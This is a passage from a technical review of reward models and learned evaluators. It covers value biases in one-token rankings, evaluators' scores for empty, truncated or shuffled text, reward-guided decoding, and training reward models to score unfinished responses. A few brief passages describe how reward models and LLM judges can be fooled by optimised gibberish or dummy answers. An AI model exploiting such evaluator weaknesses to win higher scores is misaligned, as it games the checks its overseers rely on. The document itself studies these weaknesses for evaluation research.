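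Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. "Freedom" scored 0.11 higher than "LOVE", which gives it a predicted 53% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The same model scored lower-case "love" at 2.28, so capitalizing the word raised its score by almost a full point, about nine times the gap between "freedom" and "LOVE". The top rank of "freedom" is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model scores freedom above love in general.

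Christian and colleagues also found names of minority groups near the bottom. In the Llama-based ranking, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score. They suspect that the reward model learns to score such words low because they appear mostly in unsafe or rejected training examples. The scores may also be low because nouns for kinds of people are odd answers to this question. For example, "pathologist" scored −9.25 in the Gemma-based model, close to the bottom.

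### Disagreement between reward models

Raw scores can't be compared between models. The ten models' average scores on the tokens they all share ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, and two successive versions of one 27-billion-parameter model averaged −30.4 and −9.3. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Christian and colleagues compared rankings. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

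Token rankings were positively correlated between every pair of models, though the strength of the correlation varied widely. Rankings were most alike for models with similar positions on RewardBench, and a shared base model added to the similarity.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the effect of the base model. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared only words from lists compiled by psychologists, which excluded code fragments. Llama-based reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The underlying language models showed the same split before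 reward training, in the probabilities they gave these words.

To isolate the cause, the group trained reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the base model. The gap between Gemma and Llama was widest at the start of training, narrowed until about a third of the way through, and then held steady. More data helped, and around 100,000 preference pairs seemed necessary to reduce the gap. But a large gap remained in models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, using a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

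The 2025 paper attributed the crimes and slurs at the bottom of one ranking above to training for harmlessness, and the code at the bottom of the other to training for helpfulness. But the follow-up notes that both models learned from the same preference data, so the difference more likely comes from the base models. Hase and colleagues would count the choice of base model as part of the model prior. Preference data probably do little to constrain one-word answers to grand questions, even when the answer is as ordinary as "Love".

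### Reversing the question

A one-token score seems to combine how well the token answers the question with whether it is an acceptable reply to any question. Christian and colleagues replaced "greatest" in the question with "best" and then with "worst". "Best" gave nearly the same ranking as "greatest". "Worst" raised the scores of negative words but did not fully reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored low for both "greatest" and "worst", and a few scored high for both, including "sonder" and noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible".

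When the question asked for the best thing, scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. When it asked for the worst, the slope was steeper among negative words, but in only five models. The paper compares this to a framing effect in people, who attend to attractions when choosing a holiday and to drawbacks when deciding which holiday to cancel. Proper grading could also explain the pattern, since an evaluator that graded the answers correctly would show much the same slopes. When the question asks for the worst thing, "annoyance" and "genocide" differ a lot as answers, while "kindness" and "joy" are about equally wrong.

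Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment.

| Question | Models that scored frequent words higher | The same, controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sentiment accounts for much of the effect on "best" and almost none of it on "worst". The rest may come from the base models, which were trained to predict text and therefore give common words higher probabilities. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require a reward model to keep this bias toward common words, but it removes the bias only if the preference pairs happen to penalize it.

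### Comparison with human rankings

Volunteers on the website EloEverything see two items from Wikipedia, with pictures, and choose which they "rank higher". Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices by 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 items. Many of the items' names are longer than one word, so the researchers changed the question for the reward models to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and scored each item's name as the reply.

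The average $\tau$ between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, meaning the two rankings put about 65% of item pairs in the same order. Between two models, the average $\tau$ was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. Agreement with people was weaker for the 100 items that people ranked lowest ($\tau$ = 0.08) than for the 100 they ranked highest ($\tau$ = 0.19). People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it considerably higher.

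The 0.29 is only modest evidence that the reward models misjudge what people value. The site's users were self-selected, saw pictures, and chose between items rather than grading replies. People ranked "Electronics" 78th and the models ranked it 3,966th on average, perhaps because a person can rank electronics above most things and still find the word an odd answer to "what is the greatest ever?". The gap for "Black people", which people ranked about 200th and the models 6,591st on average, is harder to explain this way because the revised question explicitly allowed persons and concepts.

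### How natural a one-word reply is

The prompt makes the one-token response "Love" complete, unlike most fragments. A person can grade it without wondering what is missing, so it makes sense to ask how good people would find this exact text. The reward models may still have seen few such exchanges in training, because preference datasets consist mainly of longer responses. A short correct reply can also lose marks for being short.

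Much of the vocabulary stays off-distribution even with this prompt. When a language model gives the token "Har" a high probability after the question, the token is the start of a longer word, presumably "Harmony". The 2026 follow-up lists "Har", "Cur", "Wis" and "Lib", which make sense as beginnings of words, among the tokens to which a Llama model gave more probability than a Gemma model did. But a reward model that receives "Har" as a finished reply is scoring only part of a word, so the token's high probability doesn't imply a high reward. "The" also ranks high among the first tokens that language models would write, but it is useless as an answer.

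Code fragments, control tokens and blank space are even stranger as responses. Nearly any reader would reject ".assertFalse" as the greatest thing ever, so its low score is reasonable. But there is no human standard for whether it should score above or below a row of number signs, and a ranking of the full vocabulary includes thousands of such comparisons. Statistics over all tokens, such as the average score or the agreement between two models, mix these arbitrary orderings with meaningful ones, so the results on word lists and EloEverything items are better evidence about values.

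For one prompt, the study gives each model's score for every possible one-token response. These scores are a much weaker guide to how the models score paragraphs, because a reward model scores a text as a whole and doesn't add up the scores of its words. A word that scores −11 alone might do no harm in a sensible sentence. Christian and colleagues also searched for high- and low-scoring replies of several tokens and saw similar patterns, but the search couldn't cover all the possibilities, and they did not test the framing effect or the agreement with people on longer replies.

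### Empty and shuffled translations

An evaluator's score for damaged text is easier to interpret alongside its score for text with no relevant content. Machine translation researchers have measured the second kind of score for COMET, a neural network that reads a source sentence, a translation and usually a human reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. COMET learns from absolute ratings, unlike a Bradley-Terry model, and these are rescaled from 0–100 to 0–1. Under the rating guidelines, 0 means that a translation preserves none of the meaning, so an empty translation should get 0.

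It doesn't. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested versions of the metric from 2022, an older system by now. They compared real machine translations with empty lines, with fluent human sentences that had nothing to do with the source, and with those same unrelated sentences after shuffling their words. The average scores of the version that uses references were:

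| Translation | English to German | English to Chinese | German to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Empty | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Fluent but unrelated | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| Unrelated, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

On average, COMET scores real translations well above all three controls, but reading a score of 0.35 as "about a third of the meaning survives" would be badly wrong. An empty line scores higher than shuffled words for translation into German but lower for translation into Chinese, so there is no natural choice for the score of "nothing". Occasionally, a real translation scored below an empty line for the same source sentence. This happened to at most 6 translations per language pair when COMET used references, and to 8 of 550 German-to-English translations in the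 reference-free version.

The score of an empty translation also changed from one source sentence to the next, so part of a COMET score depends on the source sentence and not on the translation. This is probably because typical ratings differ between kinds of training data. Average human ratings ranged from 0.51 for one language pair to 0.91 for another. When Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of its English-to-German examples, its average score for one fixed set of German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790, while its average for Chinese stayed at 0.770.

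This matters for any method that measures a response's parts against an empty response. Nikulkov scores an empty response as 0, which is harmless if everyone knows this is a convention. With COMET's actual outputs, the total to be divided among the parts would be the full score minus the score for an empty response, which varies with the source.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend overriding the metric and setting empty translations to 0. For *MetricX-24* (2024), another learned translation metric, Google's developers instead added synthetic failures to the training data, each with a fixed rating: empty strings, gibberish made of randomly drawn words, and translations missing a sentence or the last 20% to 80% of their words. Google rated the damaged text itself, whereas Hase and colleagues kept the original label in their Counterfactual Training.

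### Truncated texts and misplaced errors

Cutting off the end of a text removes information and usually leaves a broken sentence, so a metric's score should fall as the cut gets longer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. Versions of many metrics popular at the time failed, including BERTScore, BARTScore, UniEval and reference-free COMET.

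BERTScore compares the internal vectors of the tokens in a summary with those in a human-written reference. Its precision measures how well the summary's tokens match something in the reference, its recall measures how much of the reference has a match in the summary, and its F-score combines the two. BERTScore failed to detect truncation in news summaries because, as the researchers cut them shorter, recall fell but precision rose enough to cancel the loss. They think the cut removed the tokens that matched worst, because the openings of different summaries of one article overlap more than the endings. Every metric passed on a set of mostly single-sentence translations that closely resembled their references, so whether a metric detects truncation can depend on the texts as well as on the metric.

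A second test varied the position of an error. The metric MAUVE compares a collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones, representing each text by a language model's hidden state at the final token. He et al. replaced ten consecutive tokens in each text with random ones. When MAUVE used GPT-2, intact texts scored 0.961. Random tokens lowered the score to 0.949 at the start of the text, 0.898 in the middle and 0.005 at the end. With RoBERTa, the score was 0.1 or less wherever the random tokens were. GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens, so its final hidden state reflected little of the earlier damage.

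Ordinary reward models also compute their score from the last token. Their advantage over MAUVE is that preference training adjusts the network so that the final state carries the information that determines the verdicts, whereas GPT-2 had no such training. Even so, anyone who deletes sentences from a response one by one should check whether late deletions have larger effects than early ones regardless of what the sentences say. Missingness bias in text could easily take this form.

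### Dummy answers for LLM judges

With an LLM judge, the equivalent control is an answer that can't be right. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges trivia questions with reference answers and told them to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". In each of three sets of runs, the answer being judged was the same kind for every question: "Yes", "Sure", or a copy of the question. In the remaining runs, it was one of the reference answers, word for word.

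Most judges marked the repeated question wrong. More of them accepted "Yes" and "Sure", and Llama-2 70B accepted many dummy answers even though it agreed with people fairly well on ordinary ones. Some judges occasionally marked the verbatim reference answer incorrect. Thakur and colleagues suggest that when an answer is unrelated to the question, a judge may mistakenly grade a reference answer instead and mark it correct, but they did not test this.

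Their estimate of leniency offers another explanation. They modeled each judge as giving the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answering "correct" at a fixed rate, which was 0.99 for Llama-2 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4. A judge that answers "correct" almost every time it fails to judge properly will accept many strange inputs, whatever caused the failure. Its acceptance of an answer with a part missing is therefore weak evidence about whether that part mattered.

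All of these judges are old by 2026 standards, and the weakest results come from models that few people would now use for grading.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Light damage to a text has little effect on how accurately newer evaluators pick the better of two responses. In *reWordBench* (2025), a test of reward models on transformed inputs, the effect of random word deletion on ten evaluators ranged from a gain of one percentage point in accuracy to a loss of four. Christian and colleagues had also studied several of the ten. Stable accuracy doesn't show that the scores themselves were stable, because the better response still wins if deletion lowers both scores by about the same amount.

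Judges can still mis-score heavily damaged text in individual cases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a yes-or-no question where the complete and correct reply, "no", scored 2 and a jumble of unrelated questions scored 4. The paper attributes this to a bias toward long answers. One example can't show how often this happens.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, ran the scrambled-text control on two recent reward models, using 100 prompts and sequences of 2,048 random tokens. The Llama-based model, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, gave the random sequences an average score of −3.42 and GPT-5's reference answers an average of 17.48. The Qwen-based model's averages were −7.94 for the random sequences and 8.12 for the reference answers. The gaps of about 21 and 16 points are meaningful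 because each model scored both kinds of text on the same prompts. No random sequence outscored its reference answer with the Llama-based model, and 1% did with the Qwen-based model.

These reward models thus reject random nonsense easily, but nonsense optimized for a high score can score higher than good answers. Trying thousands of deletions and keeping the highest-scoring version is a mild form of such optimization. The version it selects therefore deserves more suspicion than a text with the same score produced by deleting one sentence, which involves no optimization.

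## Scoring unfinished responses with ordinary reward models

Some systems need to score a response before it is finished. The main example is reward-guided decoding, in which a reward model steers a language model while it writes. Many of these systems use ordinary reward models, which were trained only on comparisons of finished responses. Researchers disagree about how well this can work. Some have found that a prefix's score predicts the finished response's score, while others have found that prefix scores identify the better of two responses barely more often than chance.

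### Reward-guided decoding

A language model writes by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adding one token to the text, and repeating. In 2024 Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published ARGS, a method that lets a reward model influence each choice. The software takes the most probable next tokens, perhaps ten of them, appends each in turn to the text so far, and scores the resulting prefixes. In the rule that Rashid and colleagues give for ARGS, a candidate token $t$ receives the total

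$$\text{total}(t) = \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{1:k}) + w\, r(x, y_{1:k}t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model's probability for $t$ after the prompt $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of the response, $y_{1:k}t$ is the prefix with $t$ added, and $w$ sets how much the reward counts. The software adds the token with the highest total or samples one with probabilities that favor high totals. The language model's weights never change, so developers avoid the expense of RLHF and can switch reward models at any time.

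Suppose the pen solution has reached "Four pens cost 4 × 3 =" and the language model gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and "13" a probability of 0.3. Their log probabilities differ by 0.69. With $w = 1$, the wrong number gets the higher combined score if the reward model scores its prefix more than 0.69 points above the other one. The arbitrary constant in reward scores cancels because both prefixes answer the same prompt. But the reward model has to distinguish two fragments that differ only in their last token.

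Scoring every candidate token is slow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, counted 5,120 calls to the reward model for one response of 128 tokens, with 40 candidates per token. Their method generates a segment of several tokens, scores the prefix that ends there, and keeps or rejects the segment. It needed about 39 reward model calls per response and cut the time for 100 responses from 239 minutes to 76. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, use fixed blocks of 32 tokens. In the basic version, the language model generates 30 candidates for the next block, and the software keeps the one that gives the highest-scoring prefix. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) points out that such a method becomes best-of-N sampling if the blocks are long enough to hold a whole response.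 The reward model then scores only finished responses.

### Two ways to score a prefix

In most current reward models, hidden states reflect only the text so far, so a researcher can score part of a response by running the model over the whole response and reading the linear layer's output at a middle token. The researcher can also cut the text at that token, add a closing marker and score the result as if it were complete. The two scores differ because the second comes from the hidden state at the marker. Nikulkov saw large jumps in score at the closing marker even in a model he had trained to keep its scores consistent along a response.

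Both scores have a weakness. The linear layer was trained on hidden states at closing markers, and the hidden state at a word like "the" may be quite different. Adding the marker gives the layer a familiar position, but the response then seems to end there. A low score could be correct for an answer that stops mid-sentence without measuring how promising its beginning was.

Some reward models can score a prefix only if the rest of the response is cut off. This is true of those built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller network used in several of the experiments below, because each token's hidden state depends on the tokens after it as well as those before. A DeBERTa reward model normally computes its score at a special token at the start of the input, so the scoring position is the same in training and use, however short the text.

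### What the loss leaves undetermined

Rashid and colleagues prove a theorem about reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full responses: such a model may assign any value at all to a prefix. The argument needs only addition. Take a response $y$ with $n$ tokens, the last of which is a closing marker, and suppose that training has settled its score at $R$. Write each prefix's score as a running total of token rewards, starting from zero:

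$$r(x, y_{1:k}) = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k$$

Training requires only that $d_1 + \dots + d_n = R$, which is one equation with $n$ unknowns. The prefix scores $v_1, \dots, v_{n-1}$ can be any numbers. If $d_1 = v_1$, $d_k = v_k - v_{k-1}$ for $1 < k < n$, and $d_n = R - v_{n-1}$, then every $v$ cancels in the sum, leaving $R$. The loss contains only the scores of full responses, so it is the same for every choice of prefix scores.

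Responses that begin alike cause no conflict, because they share the scores of their common prefixes and the later tokens in each response account for the rest of its score. Every finished response ends in an end-of-sequence token, so none can be the beginning of another.

If a three-token response scores 5, its two shorter prefixes could score 0 and 0, or 40 and −7. Rashid and colleagues give an example of the first kind, a model that assigns zero reward to every token except the last, which receives the entire score. Such a model ranks finished responses well, but under the ARGS rule it adds zero to every candidate's total until the last step, so the language model writes almost exactly what it would have written unaided. RLHF, by contrast, generally changes the probabilities at every position. A model with misleading prefix scores would be worse, since it could steer the text toward bad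 responses and still have the same loss.

The theorem describes which scores the loss allows, but a trained network's scores may be much more orderly. A sufficiently flexible network could also give any score to a finished response missing from the training comparisons without affecting its training loss. Yet reward models usually rank new responses sensibly, because the same weights process every text and similar texts tend to get similar scores. Prefixes depend more heavily on this generalization, since unlimited comparisons would determine the scores of all finished responses (up to a constant for each prompt) but not those of prefixes. Still, a prefix that ends at a full stop often resembles a short finished response, so some of what the network learned about finished responses probably applies to it.

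Even a perfect reward model would need a definition of what a prefix is worth. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one prefix leads to a response scoring 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to a response scoring 4. The second prefix has the better expected score (4 against 0), but the first has the better best possible score (6 against 4). They prefer to value a prefix by its best possible score, because the expected score depends on the language model that the guidance is supposed to improve. That seems right if the guidance can reliably steer the rest of the response to the 6, but otherwise the first prefix is a bad gamble.

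### Correlations between prefix and final scores

Quamar and colleagues tested whether prefix scores are informative on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the responses, and a DeBERTa reward model scored them after each block. Quamar and colleagues call their evaluators process reward models, but this one is a general-purpose model trained on human preferences. The Pearson correlation between prefix and final scores was 0.51 after one block and 0.97 after three. Kendall's $\tau$ rose from 0.42 to 0.84, which means the share of pairs ranked in the same order by both scores rose from 71% to 92%.

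Other reward models gave similar results. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the final score, using five responses per instruction. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) finds that the difference in score between two prefixes grows with their length, and treats comparisons of short prefixes as less reliable.

Li and colleagues argue that the place of the cut matters most. They cut where the language model becomes uncertain about the next token. Uncertainty here means the entropy of the model's probabilities,

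$$H = -\sum_{t} \pi(t \mid x, y_{1:k}) \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{1:k})$$

which is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are possible. A language model is usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less so at the start of a new one, so a high $H$ suggests that a unit of meaning has just ended. On HH-RLHF, prefixes that ended at such points had scores that correlated more strongly with the final score than prefixes of fixed length did. They also picked the better response more accurately, coming close to the accuracy of full responses.

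*TreeBoN* (2024) disputes the usefulness of such scores. It uses an ordinary reward model to score two example responses sentence by sentence, and the scores swing so much that a response with a low score early on can still finish high. These examples are consistent with the correlations. A correlation of 0.51 means that a straight-line prediction from the prefix score accounts for only 26% of the variation in final scores, so many such reversals are possible.

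### Choosing between responses at the halfway point

Nikulkov tested reward models on ranking pairs of responses, which is closer to their intended use. He trained seven ordinary reward models on 90% of a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on the rest. For each pair, he checked whether the better response scored higher at the final token, and whether it already scored higher at its middle token. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

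| Base model | Accuracy at the end (%) | Accuracy at the middle token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 |

With roughly 8,000 test pairs, chance should move these figures by only about half a point, so the two largest models' 60% is a real but weak signal. When Nikulkov trained Llama-based models on three datasets, including HH-RLHF, and tested each on all three, middle-token accuracy stayed between 48.9% and 53.8%, so the choice of dataset doesn't explain the low figures. The first halves were informative, since a 32B model with additional training on prefixes reached 88.9%.

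Rashid and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with human judgment on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, and left ten whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, from shortest to longest, and on 80% of the whole ones. With ties removed, each percentage is based on at most ten pairs, and 43% matches 3 out of 7. In samples this small, the difference between 50% and 80% could easily be due to chance.

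### Possible reasons for the gap

One difference is that Quamar and colleagues compared the prefix score with the same model's final score, while Nikulkov compared it with the recorded verdict on the pair, which the final score sometimes gets wrong too. Suppose a prefix score agrees with the final score on 71% of pairs, the final score agrees with the verdict on 92%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The prefix score would then match the verdict on 0.71 × 0.92 + 0.29 × 0.08, or about 68%, of pairs. This accounts for some of the gap, but Nikulkov's Llama-based model reached only 51%.

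Prefix scores could correlate with final scores simply because a reward model scores replies to some prompts higher than replies to others. For example, the prefix score could be $a + u$ and the final score $a + v$, where $a$ is the same for all replies to a prompt and $u$ and $v$ are unrelated. If the three parts have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5, even though the prefix scores don't help choose between replies to the same prompt. Quamar and colleagues do not state whether they computed their correlations within prompts, so part of their 0.51 correlation may come from differences between prompts. Nikulkov's comparisons avoid this problem because the replies in each pair share a prompt.

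But differences between prompts can't be the whole explanation. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes a method that starts many responses to one prompt and abandons those with low scores partway through, so its prefix scores must distinguish between responses to the same prompt. The correlations between prefix and final scores were still positive when computed separately for each of 100 prompts.

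The highest correlations come from prefixes that were almost complete. Quamar and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens, so three 32-token blocks make up at least 75% of a response. Any response that ended within 96 tokens was already whole, so its prefix score and final score were identical. In the *InCo-DPO* plot, responses shorter than 100 tokens form a straight line for the same reason. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore unsurprising and shows little about half-finished text. The correlation of 0.51 after one block is more relevant, though 32 tokens may be half or more of a short response.

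Length can also raise the correlations. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes score higher on average. If an experimenter cuts every response at the same fraction of its length, long responses yield long prefixes, so length raises the scores of both the prefix and the full response. With blocks of fixed size, this matters only for responses that end before the cut. Length explains much less of Nikulkov's results. A preference for long texts would push the middle-token accuracy above 50% if the better responses tended to be longer and below 50% if they tended to be shorter, but it wouldn't hide information about quality that the scores otherwise contained.

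The effect of length counts against a stronger claim by Li and colleagues, that an ordinary reward model approximates the expected final score when responses are cut in the right places. The expected final score, averaged over many responses from the same writer, is the same at every point because unexpectedly good and bad continuations cancel out. Scores that drift upward as the text grows therefore can't equal the expected final score at every point. They may still rank prefixes of equal length correctly, and Li and colleagues' method allows for the drift by requiring a higher score from longer prefixes.

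The way the experimenters read the score is probably the largest part of the explanation. Nikulkov read his scores at middle tokens, where the linear layer had not been trained. In his Llama-based model, the score changed by about 3 points (root mean square) from one token to the next. At the end of a response, a 3-point lead would mean a 95% predicted chance of winning. If one response's first half ends on "the" and the other's on a comma, the difference between those tokens could easily affect the scores more than everything before them. The scores of the 14B and 32B models changed least from token to token, by about 1.3 and 1.0 points, and these models had the highest middle-token accuracy. They are also the largest models, so size could explain both results.

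Quamar and colleagues' DeBERTa model always computed its score at a position it had been trained to use. The results on where to cut fit the same explanation. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* warns that a cut at an arbitrary token can lower the score of the better prefix, for instance by leaving half a word at the end. Cutting where a unit of meaning ends avoids this. Li and colleagues also tried cutting at every full stop. GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated the finished responses slightly higher than those from the entropy rule, though the method took more computation. The benefit may therefore come from cutting at natural boundaries, whichever rule is used to find them.

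The explanation isn't proved, because these experiments also differ in their reward models, texts and where they cut the responses. Rashid and colleagues' comparison with human judgments, which presumably used a DeBERTa model on cut text, found no agreement beyond chance, but it covered few pairs. A better test would use one reward model to score the same set of half responses with and without a closing marker. If accuracy rose well above 50% with the marker, the model could judge half a response, and Nikulkov's figures would describe only its outputs at middle tokens.

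### Results of following the scores

If prefix scores were pure noise, guiding generation with them shouldn't improve the finished text. Rashid and colleagues compared ARGS with ordinary random sampling on summaries of Reddit posts and graded the results with a separate reward model. The average score rose from −0.11 to 1.57, several times the statistical uncertainty. However, ARGS always took the token with the highest total, while random sampling sometimes picks unlikely tokens, and avoiding those may itself improve a summary. In a translation experiment where the unguided model also took its most probable token each time, ARGS showed no sign of a benefit. The average quality score fell from 31.7 to 29.4, which is within the margin of error.

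A high score from the reward model that guided the responses is even weaker evidence. When Li and colleagues applied ARGS to a Mistral language model, the guiding model's average score for the finished responses rose from 5.05 to 8.85, while a second reward model's average fell from 6.05 to 2.05. GPT-4's ratings rose slightly, from 7.05 to 7.57 out of 10, so it isn't clear that the responses got worse, but most of the gain on the first reward model evidently didn't carry over to the second. Their own method raised the guiding model's average to 12.49, but the second model's only to 6.14.

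The most favorable results come from Quamar and colleagues, who used GPT-4.1 to judge the harmlessness of responses to 300 prompts. They compared the basic block method with best-of-30 sampling, which generates the same number of tokens but selects only among finished responses. For six of eight language models, the block method beat unguided text more often than best-of-30 did. With Llama 3.1 8B, the block method beat unguided text in 76% of comparisons, and best-of-30 did so in 69%. Harmlessness may be unusually easy to score from a prefix. A mathematical solution can go wrong in its last line, but if a model asked how to hack someone's computer begins with "It's best to avoid hacking", those first few words largely determine whether the response is judged harmless.

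## Training reward models to score unfinished responses

Preference data on finished responses don't determine how a reward model scores prefixes, so a developer who wants those scores to be meaningful has to decide what they should mean and train the model accordingly. A common choice is the average score the response would get once it was finished.

### An expected final score, worked out

Take the pen solution that starts with a slip, "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 13 dollars." Suppose it can continue in three ways:

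| Ending | Probability | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the slip forward and gives 7 dollars | 0.5 | −2 |
| Notices the slip and gives 8 dollars | 0.3 | 4 |
| Stops without working out the change | 0.2 | −3 |

The expected final score is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.4. No ending gets −0.4, but the number can be used to compare this opening with others to the same prompt. An opening with an expected score of 1, for example, would lead to a higher final score on average.

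The expected score changes as the text grows. If the next words are "Wait, 4 × 3 is 12", the good ending becomes certain and the expected score rises to 4. If the next words rule that ending out, the expected score falls to about −2.3, the weighted average of the other two endings' scores. The rise has probability 0.3 and the fall has probability 0.7, so the average score after the next words is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−2.3), or about −0.4, the same as before them. The expected score can change a lot as words are added, but the probability-weighted average of its possible next values always equals its current value.

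### The two added loss terms

Nikulkov calls his method temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM). It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses and adds two terms for each response in a pair. Write $r_k$ for the score at the $k$th token and $r_n$ for the score at the last one:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<n} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_n]\big)^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<n} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

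The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, so training treats the number in brackets as fixed and adjusts only the earlier score. The lookahead term pulls each prefix score toward the final score, and the smoothness term pulls it toward the score one token later. Neither term needs new labels or changes to the network.

To see why the lookahead term produces an expectation, imagine that the training data contain the slip many times, with the three endings in the proportions above. The term pulls the prefix score toward −2 half the time, toward 4 in 30% of cases and toward −3 in the rest. If the network settles on a score $v$, the average squared error is

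$$0.5(v+2)^2 + 0.3(v-4)^2 + 0.2(v+3)^2 = 8.44 + (v+0.4)^2$$

The 8.44 is the variance of the final scores, which no choice of $v$ can reduce. The second part is zero only at $v = -0.4$. Setting $v$ to −2, the score of the most likely ending, would give an error of 11.0. Nikulkov's first lemma is the general result that the conditional expectation uniquely minimizes the squared error, and its proof uses the same split into two parts.

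The smoothness term leads to the same result, as working backward from the final token shows. At the second-to-last token, the best score is the expected final score given the text so far. One token earlier, the best score is the expected value of that expectation, which is again the expected final score given the text so far. Repeating the argument back to the first token proves Nikulkov's second lemma. The lemma depends on the stop-gradient, without which the term would also pull each score toward the previous one, and the minimizer would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next score.

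Nikulkov also uses a stop-gradient in the lookahead term because, he says, accuracy on finished responses otherwise degrades faster. But when he gave the lookahead term a weight of 1 and left out the smoothness term, accuracy on finished responses was lower with the stop-gradient (72.8%) than without it (83.8%). At 0.01, the weight he finally chose, the difference is negligible.

The lemmas describe an ideal that real data can't supply. Most long prefixes occur only once in a preference dataset, with one ending, so a network that fitted the data perfectly would give each of these prefixes the score of its one ending. The network approximates an average over possible endings only because similar prefixes share the same weights, so the quality of the estimate depends on which prefixes the network treats as similar.

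### The link to value functions

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the expected total reward from a given state onward. Here the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the only reward comes at the end, so the value of a prefix is its expected final score. The two added terms match the two standard ways of training a value function. The lookahead term compares each estimate with the final result, as in Monte Carlo learning, and the smoothness term compares each estimate with the next one, as in temporal-difference learning.

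The match allowed Nikulkov to use one frozen TCRM as both the reward model and the value model in PPO, a common training algorithm for RLHF that normally needs a separate model for each. This cut peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. On a different reward model, the resulting language model's responses scored about the same as those from ordinary PPO.

The link also makes Nikulkov's convention of scoring an empty response as 0 look awkward. If the score is read as an expected final score, an empty response should get the average score of responses to that prompt, which would be 0 only by coincidence.

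### Accuracy on half responses

Nikulkov trained TCRM versions of the seven reward models whose middle-token accuracy had been close to chance.

| Base model | TCRM accuracy at the middle token (%) | TCRM accuracy at the end (%) | Change at the end from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.5 | 84.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 57.6 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.1 | 89.7 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.3 | 90.4 | +0.1 |
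| Qwen3 14B | 88.7 | 93.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 88.9 | 93.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.7 | 92.5 | −0.1 |

Accuracy on finished responses hardly changed. Accuracy at the middle token rose for every model, to between 57.6% and 88.9%. It did not increase steadily with size, since the 1.7B model did worse than the 0.6B one, and the 8B Qwen model did worse than the 4B one. Some of the improvement may come from reading the score at positions that training now covers, rather than from the network extracting more from the text.

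The results depend on the balance between the terms. For the Llama model, middle-token accuracy reached 77.9% with lookahead alone but only 61.1% with smoothness alone at its chosen weight. Much larger weights damaged the scores of finished responses.

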